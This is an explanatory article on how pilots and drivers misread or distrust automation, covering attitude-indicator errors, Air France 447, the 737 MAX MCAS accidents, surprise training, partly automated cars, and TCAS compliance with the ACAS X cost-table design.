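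A similar accident happened at Perm in September 2008, when a Boeing 737 crashed and killed 88 people. *Misgauged Recovery* (Lacagnina, 2010) summarises the Russian investigation. The captain had flown about 2,700 hours as co-pilot of a Tupolev 134, which has the Eastern display, and 1,190 hours in 737s. The co-pilot lost control at night in cloud and handed him the aircraft in a 30° left bank. The captain steered left, and the aircraft rolled almost all the way over before it dived into the ground. The investigators counted his lack of skill with the Western display among the contributing factors. But he was also tired and had been drinking, his training had serious gaps, and the engines were pulling unevenly, so the case adds only a little to the evidence from Crossair.

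### Western pilots make the error too

Soviet training cannot be the whole explanation, because pilots make the same mistake in experiments that involve no change of display. Van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020), in *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, tested 18 airline pilots on a moving-horizon display. They gave the pilots a distracting task and covered the display. In some runs, the simulator tilted too slowly for the pilots to notice, then rolled back quickly enough for them to feel it. The display then reappeared, and the pilots had to level the wings immediately.

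| What the pilots felt | What the display showed | Rolled the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| No roll | A 30° bank | 6.9% |
| A roll to one side | A 30° bank to the other side | 19.4% |
| A roll to one side | Level wings | 0% |

In the last condition the pilots felt a roll but made no errors, so they were looking at the instrument and not just reacting to their senses. The misleading motion gave them a wrong expectation that made them misread a tilted horizon.

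Surprise had a large effect that the average does not show. The first time the motion contradicted the display, 7 of the 18 pilots (38.9%) rolled the wrong way, but by the fourth time none did. The experiment did not test whether this improvement lasts. The error rates of 6.9% and 38.9% happen to be close to the handbook's estimates for reversed controls in normal conditions and under high stress, although the pilots faced a misleading sensation rather than an emergency.

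The more experienced pilots did no better. Pilots with more than 10,000 flight hours made errors in 20.0% of the misleading runs, compared with 18.8% for those with fewer than 5,000 hours. With only 18 pilots, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it showed no sign of the large advantage one might expect from so much more experience.

General flying skill does seem to help. In *Expectation Causes Misperception of the Attitude Indicator in Nonpilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2020), 20 people without flying experience made the error 75% of the time when they were led to expect a bank in the wrong direction. *In-flight spatial disorientation induces roll reversal errors when using the attitude indicator* (Landman, Davies and colleagues, 2019) found that misleading motion in a real aircraft made errors 2.6 times as common among 40 non-pilots. Many of these non-pilots also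 steered away from level flight when the display showed the wings already level, which the airline pilots never did.

### What a better display can gain

Van Droogenbroeck, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Bank Angle Representation of the Attitude Indicator*, tried to improve the Western display without changing how it moves. They added converging lines on the ground, a colour gradient and a shadow under the aircraft symbol to make the horizon look more like a background. Twenty-five airline pilots, who averaged more than 12,000 flight hours, took part. On the first run in which the motion contradicted the display, 52.2% of those with usable data steered the wrong way.

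The new display did not help. Pilots reacted about 0.03 seconds more slowly with it, and their median error rate was 2.0%, compared with 2.1% with the old display. Yet 56% of them preferred the new display and 36% the old one, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have introduced a display with no measured benefit.

In *Using depth information to improve display interpretation*, Arrundell (2021) put the aircraft symbol on a separate layer in front of the horizon. This did not significantly reduce errors among 23 non-pilots or 18 pilots. However, Arrundell cites earlier studies in which people made fewer errors when the horizon line extended further across the display, and in which a moving aircraft symbol had a clear advantage over a moving horizon.

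That advantage does not settle which display an airline should use. *Neurobiological differences in mental rotation and instrument interpretation in airline pilots* notes that each design has benefits that depend on context and training, and that aviation has reached no consensus. Changing how the display moves would also mean retraining pilots, which Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues warn could cause errors. The Soviet Union made the opposite change, and its pilots had trouble with it for decades. The design that suits beginners best can be dangerous for people who have spent years with another, so the best time to choose is before anyone has learned to use either.

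### Why an old response comes back

Laboratory studies of habit suggest one reason a pilot who knows the new display well can still react as if it were the old one. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues taught people to press a particular key for each of several symbols. After the participants had practiced for days, the researchers swapped the keys for some symbols, and the participants learned the new pairs. They pressed the new key when they had enough time, but often pressed the old one when they had to respond very quickly.

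According to the researchers, a familiar symbol triggers the old response quickly, while the new one takes longer to prepare. With enough time, the new response replaces the old one before the person acts, so the habit doesn't appear in an ordinary test. A pilot could likewise pass every check flight on a new display and still be prone to the old response in an emergency.

This explains a pilot's wrong first movement better than it explains a crash. In the simulator, pilots soon corrected their errors, and the wrong-way rolls in the misleading runs averaged less than 4°. The Crossair captain had about 20 seconds to notice his mistake. Something must have kept him believing the wrong interpretation, perhaps the many cues that seemed to confirm a left turn.

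Stress or a second task might do this by leaving less attention for the newer response, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) had some volunteers hold a hand in ice-cold water while someone watched. All the volunteers then learned which choices earned them which foods, and ate one of the foods until they were full. Unstressed people chose that food less often afterwards, but stressed people kept choosing it. Smeets, van Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2019) ran two similar studies and could not reproduce the overall effect, finding it only in people whose level of the stress hormone cortisol had risen.

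In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) had people make a series of choices for rewards while doing a second task. With the second task, people planned ahead less and relied more on repeating choices that had been rewarded before. This simpler way of choosing is not the same as a habit built up over years. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people's responses more habitual.

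The time-pressure result may explain some of these failures, since people can hide a habit when they can take their time. But participants practiced pressing keys for only a few days, which is a poor substitute for twenty years of flying, and none of the experiments tested pilots who had changed displays. There is better evidence that old responses return under time pressure than that stress generally sends people back to their habits. The evidence for the broader claim is weaker than accident reports tend to imply.

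### When the instrument is wrong

In 2016, the captain of a cargo flight read his display correctly and responded as he had learned to, but the display was wrong. Pilots often feel tilted when they are level, and *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* describes how their training teaches them to follow the instruments instead of the sensation. The simulator results suggest that this training works, since the airline pilots did not try to roll the aircraft when the display showed level flight.

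On 8 January 2016, a Bombardier CRJ200 was carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø at 33,000 feet in darkness. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the Swedish investigation, a sensor unit failed, and the captain's display showed the nose rising by 6° per second although the aircraft was still flying level. The captain exclaimed "What!" and pushed the controls forward. The aircraft dived and hit the ground 80 seconds after it began to descend, killing both pilots.

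The cockpit had three independent attitude indicators, and the co-pilot's was correct. A warning that the two main displays disagreed appeared only briefly. When a display shows an extreme attitude, it removes less important information so the pilot can concentrate on recovering. The false reading soon passed 30° nose-up, so the captain's display removed the warning and showed large red arrows, the signal to push the nose down. The pilots' manuals did not mention that the warning could disappear, and it stayed on in the simulator where they had trained.

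The designers had assumed that an extreme reading meant an extreme attitude. It could also mean a broken instrument, and in that case the display hid the evidence just when the pilots needed it. The Swedish investigators recommended that such warnings stay visible. They also called for standard phrases that pilots would use in any unexpected situation, because for the first 12 seconds the two men did little more than express surprise. (Airlines have since developed training for surprise itself.)

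Tribukait and Eiken (2017) write in *Instrument failure, stress, and spatial disorientation leading to a fatal crash* that a pilot who faces a sudden, unexpected reading may have to question the instrument before responding with the controls. The captain could have compared his display with the other two, and at 33,000 feet he had time. But pilots cannot rely on their senses instead, because their senses mislead them far more often than their instruments do. Training people to trust an instrument over their senses protects them only while the instrument is right, so they also need practice checking it against another.

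## Surprise at the controls: airline pilots and drivers of partly automated cars

The crew of Air France flight 447 also had false readings, but only for about a minute. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The pilots lost control, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigator, the BEA, found that the engines worked normally and that the control surfaces on the wings and tail followed the pilots' inputs throughout.

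### A stall warning that worked backwards

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. It then drops, even if its nose points up and its engines are at full power. Pilots learn in their first few hours of training to recover by lowering the nose.

The A330's computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and this protection stopped working. The pilots still had a stall warning, a voice repeating "stall" followed by a chirping sound. The warning relied on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. These sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers rejected their readings whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but the rule also silenced the warning in a very deep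 stall.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The less experienced co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose | Sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" | Silent |
| 46 s | The pilot at the controls selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose | Begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 min 40 s | The captain has just returned from his rest, and the aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute | Stops after 54 seconds |
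| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot lowers the nose | Starts again |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends with the nose 16° up | Has stopped and started several times |

In the second half of the fall, lowering the nose was the right action, but it brought the warning back, because the measured speed rose enough for the computers to treat the sensor readings as valid again. When the pilot raised the nose, the speed fell and the warning stopped. The BEA found that at least twice he reacted to the returning warning by pulling up. A pilot who judged his actions by whether they silenced the warning would have learned to raise the nose instead of lowering it.

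This probably did not decide the outcome. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain came back. The co-pilots had their best chance in the minute before, when the warning worked properly and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither of them mentioned it.

### Why the crew did not respond

The BEA could only infer what the pilots were thinking, but it suggests several reasons. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, so the pilots may not have picked out the new sound. The two brief warnings at the start may have seemed false. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, had vanished and reappeared, and it was now indicating that he should raise the nose.

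The pilot at the controls may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. He said he had the impression of speed, reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His training had presented high-speed stalls as just as dangerous as low-speed ones. It had also linked both to the shaking he probably felt, although on an A330 only an approaching stall causes it.

He may also have remembered the stall procedure for take-off, which called for full thrust and a nose-up attitude of 12.5°. Near 38,000 feet, the engines could not accelerate the aircraft in that attitude. He would have been using a current procedure in the wrong phase of flight, unlike a pilot who goes back to an old way of reading a display.

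The more experienced co-pilot had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator six months earlier. He noticed within 11 seconds that the speeds were wrong, yet neither pilot called for the procedure. In the simulator, crews knew roughly which failure to expect, and it could appear as a simple disagreement between readings. In flight, it came with a disconnected autopilot, several alarms and a rapid series of messages. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but did not show the pilots a message about it.

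Their stall training resembled the actual event even less. Both had experienced the stall warning in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, when they expected it and had prepared their response.

Other crews with blocked probes had also dismissed stall warnings as false and had repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure, so the BEA did not put the accident down to one weak crew. The industry's safety model relied on surprised pilots to steady the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault quickly enough to find the right procedure. The BEA pointed out that a crew that no longer understands the situation may be unable to do either.

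### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing made a similar assumption when it designed the 737 MAX. The new engines tended to push the nose up when the plane was already at a steep angle to the air. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from just one of the two angle sensors could set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

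A false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight that crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, took part in both inquiries. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond. They would notice the nose dropping, the controls getting heavier or the trim wheel turning, and immediately correct the movement. If it continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer", a known emergency with an existing procedure. They would then flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor and adjust the stabilizer by hand. On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe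 than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the broken sensor behind the movement. The test pilots therefore faced a fairly clear problem. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The shaking began around take-off, before MCAS activated.

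The movement itself was also less obvious than Boeing had supposed. Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway. MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had corrected it. Three crews faced this failure, and each responded differently:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Corrected several movements and used the cutout switches; the captain turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again | Landed safely |
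| Lion Air 610 | Corrected more than 20 movements in six minutes, but the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Partly corrected the first movement, then apparently used the cutout switches while still having to pull hard to keep the nose up; the motor was apparently back on before the last movement | 157 people died |

Boeing's simulator test left out the part of the failure most likely to confuse pilots, so it could not show that they would recognise the failure. The NTSB's criticism of the test does not depend on the outcomes of the three flights, which are too few to show how often pilots would fail. One crew succeeded despite the alerts, and the NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports.

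Telling pilots about the problem did not prevent the second accident. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that described the signs of a false reading. It told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches four months later, so they may well have understood part of the problem. But by the time they used them, the aircraft was already too far out of balance for a correct diagnosis to solve the problem.

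The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's chairman as describing a gap between the assumptions and "the real-world experiences of these crews". The FAA and the industry had known about this weakness since at least 2002, when their joint study found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

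The NTSB also called for systems that show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once. It compared the 737 MAX accidents with Air France 447. After that accident, the BEA asked European regulators to study a dedicated warning that would help pilots understand what had failed. The regulators' response was rated "partially adequate", and the recommendation was closed before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

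### Emergencies that look different from the training

Experiments support the BEA's complaint about predictable training. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies unfolded as they did in training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways.

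The pilots knew the correct responses, since they had just given them, but they had trouble recognising when to use them. Geven said that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its different forms, and that routine drills leave this out. The study did not test a better kind of training, so it could not show whether practice would solve the problem.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) also compared how airline pilots recovered from a stall when it surprised them and when they expected it. Members of the same team then tested a remedy. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that few of them knew well. All the pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour, in 14 short runs.

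Ten pilots received predictable training, in which they repeated each failure several times in a row and instructors told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For this group, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed. After the first run of each pair, they explained what had happened and what to do.

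In the main test, the right engine lost most of its power during take-off, the left engine briefly faltered, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each kind of failure separately, but not landing in this condition. The obvious response to falling speed near the runway is to add power, but with one weak engine, more power on the good side pushes the aircraft into a roll that the pilot may be unable to stop. So the pilots had to keep their speed up or land with little power.

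| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at the critical speed | 56% | 19% |

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice, especially since both groups spent about the same time flying. The varied group took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the training by how smoothly it went would probably have preferred the predictable version.

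In the same experiment, varied practice taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. Before the main test, all the pilots faced a failure unrelated to their practice, in which the airspeed reading gradually fell below the true speed. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the predictable group 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups gave the same average rating for how startled they were.

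With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit. The researchers also tested everyone on the same day, so they did not learn how long the gain lasts.

Surprise differs from startle, the fast bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening. A silent, slowly drifting instrument can surprise a pilot without startling them. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots who were more severely startled in a simulator responded more slowly to a second task, listening for sounds. The link disappeared when the researchers compared whole scenarios, probably because workload and the difficulty of flying mattered more.

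*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* suggests that varied, unexpected scenarios could reduce the fear that makes startle worse. This is plausible, but startle ratings were identical in the unrelated test, which is evidence against a broad effect from one short session.

### What regulators require

Regulators have moved towards this kind of training. Landman and colleagues noted in 2017 that new rules for commercial aviation recommended including surprise and startle when pilots practise recovering from a loss of control. The BEA had asked European regulators to require pilots to regularly practise flying by hand near a stall, including at high altitude.

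The United States set a deadline of March 2019 for new stall training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Simulators must reproduce the aircraft's behaviour at steep angles to the air. Test pilots who have stalled the real aircraft, or a similar one, evaluate the simulators. If a simulator doesn't meet the standard, operators can use it only to practise the approach to a stall. Manufacturers often lack the data to model what happens beyond that point, and a simulator that models it wrongly could teach pilots the wrong response.

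Pilots can be required to practise stalls without ever being surprised by one. Regulators want every pilot to face a comparable test, so the official checks have to be fairly standard, and airlines can train for them in the same predictable way. A pilot who knows that a session covers stalls does not have to work out that the aircraft has stalled, which the crew of flight 447 failed to do.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

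Car drivers get far less training than pilots, and they may have only seconds to respond. Many new cars have Level 2 automation, which means they can steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible for supervising them. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) studied how people supervise a car that almost never makes a mistake. They ran three experiments, which involved Volvo Cars, with 106 drivers on a test track.

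Drivers in an automated car followed another vehicle for 30 uneventful minutes. That vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automated car did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Two common remedies did not prevent the crashes. Some drivers received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders to pay attention also kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed had seen the object but did not understand that they needed to act. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else.

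Related experiments by Swedish researchers show that drivers can respond if they know they have to. Nobody crashed in a similar event when the car was designed to drive itself without supervision and issued a request to take over beforehand. The drivers' job was also different, since they were allowed to stop watching until the request came. But the result makes it unlikely that the drivers in the supervised car simply lacked the skill to steer or brake.

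A request to take over helps only if the car detects that it is about to fail. A car that misclassifies a stationary vehicle as a harmless object will not warn the driver. On flight 447 the computers did detect the inconsistent speeds, so they could have given the pilots a clearer message. Designers can fix an unclear message much more easily than a failure the system does not detect.

Drivers who do respond also seem to respond later when they are supervising the car. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people first reacted to hazards such as pedestrians significantly later when the car was driving than when they drove themselves, and they came closer to a collision. Most drivers acted ahead of time when driving manually.

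### What attention monitoring can detect

Carmakers try to keep drivers engaged by monitoring them. Some systems check for small forces on the steering wheel, and others track the driver's eyes with a camera. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. The car beeped, then switched the system off and prompted the driver to take over. Another driver found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the system off.

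These checks can catch a driver who has stopped watching. They would have missed most of the danger in the Volvo experiments, because the drivers who crashed were looking at the road ahead. A driver can also learn to nudge the wheel out of habit when the beep sounds, without thinking any harder about the road.

More recent evidence also suggests that good steering is a poor sign of readiness. Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, found that people in a driving simulator braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions turned out to be wrong, yet kept to their lane more precisely. A monitoring system that relied on steady steering might have rated these drivers as more attentive when they were slower to brake, though the experiment did not test such a system.

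The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (2026) uses the Volvo result as a warning about human control of AI, and suggests learning from airlines, which teach pilots how automated modes can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally. The accidents support that advice, but the Volvo drivers also knew that their car had limits, and reading about a limit does not give a driver practice in spotting when it matters.

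### Known failures and unknown ones

Rehearsal works very well for a known failure in a familiar form, as the 747 pilots showed. Varied practice can extend that skill to new forms of the failure and to new combinations that follow the same principles. There is not yet evidence that varied practice prepares people for failures that follow different principles. The researchers who ran the varied training left open whether there is a general skill of dealing with the unexpected.

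Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that modern aircraft have too many possible states for "if this, then that" checklists to cover. Some events will always require pilots to work out a solution on the spot. The review recommends flexible problem-solving, but this is hard to teach.

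Teaching how the system works may help more than adding another drill. The BEA thought that a better understanding of the physics of high-altitude flight could have helped the crew of flight 447 see that by climbing they would lose speed they could not regain. That knowledge applies whether the problem comes from ice, a broken sensor or something nobody has thought of.

People also need a safe way to gain time while they work out what is wrong. The BEA's account suggests that flight 447 would have remained safe if the co-pilots had kept the nose and the thrust close to their normal cruising settings until the airspeed readings returned. Pilots can do this without a diagnosis, so they can rehearse it for failures that nobody has foreseen. But a driver closing on a stationary car has to brake or steer at once, with no time to work out what is wrong, and must already expect that the car might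 fail to do so.

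## Collision warnings that pilots must obey against their own judgement

Crews of two aircraft on a collision course also have almost no time to work out what is happening, so aviation rules require pilots to follow a machine's instructions rather than decide for themselves. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control and issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close.

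### How TCAS chooses an order

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes. It then calculates how soon the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point, assuming both continue in a straight line. If both figures are small, a voice says "traffic, traffic" so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb, climb".

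*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS selects the advisory. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilots respond after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that still leaves enough distance, for example 400 feet.

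If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If each crew followed its own judgement instead, both might climb or both might descend. According to simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. If one crew does the opposite of what TCAS orders, the aircraft can collide because the other crew obeyed.

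### Überlingen

This happened on the night of 1 July 2002 over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

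| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obey about two seconds later |
| 33 | The co-pilot says that TCAS "says climb"; the instructor in command replies, "He is guiding us down" | |
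| 30 | The pilot pulls the controls back | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 27 | The pilot pushes the controls forward again | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew tell the controller that they are descending on a TCAS order |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew noticed that the two orders conflicted and discussed it, but had to choose which to believe. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, although their display showed it on the left.

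The crew had received TCAS training about a year and a half earlier, but none of them had practised realistic flight scenarios in a simulator, as the Boeing's pilots regularly had. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. The investigators also criticised the company that ran the control centre because for years it had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

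The software also had a weakness. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the Tupolev was descending and telling the Boeing's pilots to climb instead. Its logic did not allow this reversal, and engineers later changed the logic.

Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, is now explicit that pilots must follow an advisory promptly, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and then tell the controller. Once controllers know that a crew is responding to an advisory, they must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others. American rules, however, let pilots ignore an advisory if they believe that following it would be dangerous, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and stay clear of it.

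### How often pilots obey

Pilots obey much less often than the rule suggests. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) analysed radar recordings of 80,955 encounters in the United States, mostly around large airports, in which the first order was to climb or descend. These orders require at least 1,500 feet a minute, but the researchers counted pilots as complying if they reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

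| Type of encounter | Pilots complied |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 56% |
| Order to descend | 77% |
| Order to climb | 44% |
| Order that reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent | 29% |
| The same, on approach to parallel runways | 7% |

Pilots were less likely to obey a collision warning when obeying meant doing the opposite of what they were already doing. On approaches to parallel runways, pilots can often see the aircraft that set off the alarm, and they would have to abandon the landing to obey an order to climb. But the pattern also holds away from these approaches, where pilots complied with 47% of orders that reversed their movement, compared with about 68% of other orders.

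Disobedience is often harmless, because about half of American advisories concern aircraft safely separated by 500 feet. The recordings also do not show what controllers had told the pilots. But when Londner and Moss applied their results to more dangerous simulated encounters, the results implied that pilots would be least likely to comply in many of the cases where the risk of collision was highest. Using the average compliance rate for every encounter therefore made TCAS look safer than it was.

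*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) applied a stricter standard to radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Their summary of the results, *What's Going On Up There?*, covers nine million flight hours. Pilots followed 38% of advisories and either ignored the instruction or flew in the opposite direction in 58%. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by pilots' and controllers' federations, puts the share of pilots who moved in the opposite direction at 34%.

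Some of these pilots may have been slow to change course rather than unwilling, because an aircraft that is climbing when TCAS orders a descent keeps climbing for a few seconds whatever the pilot decides. But this delay can't explain all the failures. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation that published the study, acknowledged that it was not well placed to say whether these failures had made flying less safe.

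Pilots' own accounts are much more favourable. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, and the summary in *TCAS RA Not Followed* puts the share of advisories not followed at only 15%. The radar figures are better evidence of what happened, because a pilot who responded late or too gently may sincerely remember having obeyed. But radar cannot show why pilots did not follow an advisory. In 45% of such cases in the survey, the main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. Pilots who trust their eyes over the advisory may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height, and they cannot see what TCAS has told the other crew to do.

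The survey also suggests that training helps, since pilots were less likely to ignore an advisory if they had regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios and no advance warning. This fits the experiments in which varied, unannounced failures prepared pilots better than predictable ones, although the survey result could also arise because more careful airlines train more. Pilots probably need training most for advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, but *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers these only about 30% of the time.

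Manufacturers have also reduced the pilot's part in the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director, so that the aircraft can fly the advisory itself or show the pilot how to fly it. This deals with responses that are late, weak or too violent, but a pilot who disagrees with the advisory can still take over.

### Orders from a table of costs

TCAS consists of many hand-written rules, and changing one can have unexpected effects on the others. Its latest version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate despite containing few changes. In 2009 the FAA began research on a successor, ACAS X, most of it at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The designers of ACAS X specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best instruction for every situation, so the designers don't write rules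 for when to climb.

*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) gives the penalties used in an early version of the system. A near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a penalty of 1. Issuing an advisory adds 0.01, and reversing its direction adds another 0.01. Other things being equal, an advisory is therefore worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

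The computer then applies one principle over and over:

cost of an order = its immediate cost + the average cost of what may follow

In symbols, the cost of order *a* in situation *s*, with *k* seconds left, is

J<sub>k</sub>(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J<sub>k−1</sub>(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability that the situation will be s′ one second later. The "min" means that the system will then choose the available order with the lowest cost. The sum covers every situation that could follow.

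The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, when the penalty is 1 if the aircraft are too close and 0 otherwise. It then works backwards one second at a time, using those values to find the best order at each step. This method, called dynamic programming, takes account of more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe, yet Kochenderfer and colleagues completed the calculation in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The result is a table of penalties, which the aircraft's equipment checks once a second.

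In one simulated encounter, a descent scored 0.044 in the table, doing nothing scored 0.046 and a climb scored 0.055. The system ordered a descent because it had the lowest score. TCAS issued the same order six seconds later, too late to prevent a near collision.

### Why the best advice can look wrong

The three costs in that example are close together, and a pilot would have no way of seeing why a descent was slightly better. In other situations the table's advice goes against what even experts expect. Kochenderfer and colleagues give some examples from a simplified version:

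- When two aircraft are level and at almost the same height, the system may wait before issuing an advisory. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.
- An aircraft that is climbing below another may receive an order to keep climbing through the other's altitude, because there is no time to level off and pass beneath it.
- When a collision is less than five seconds away, the system may say nothing, because the simplified model assumes that pilots need five seconds to respond.

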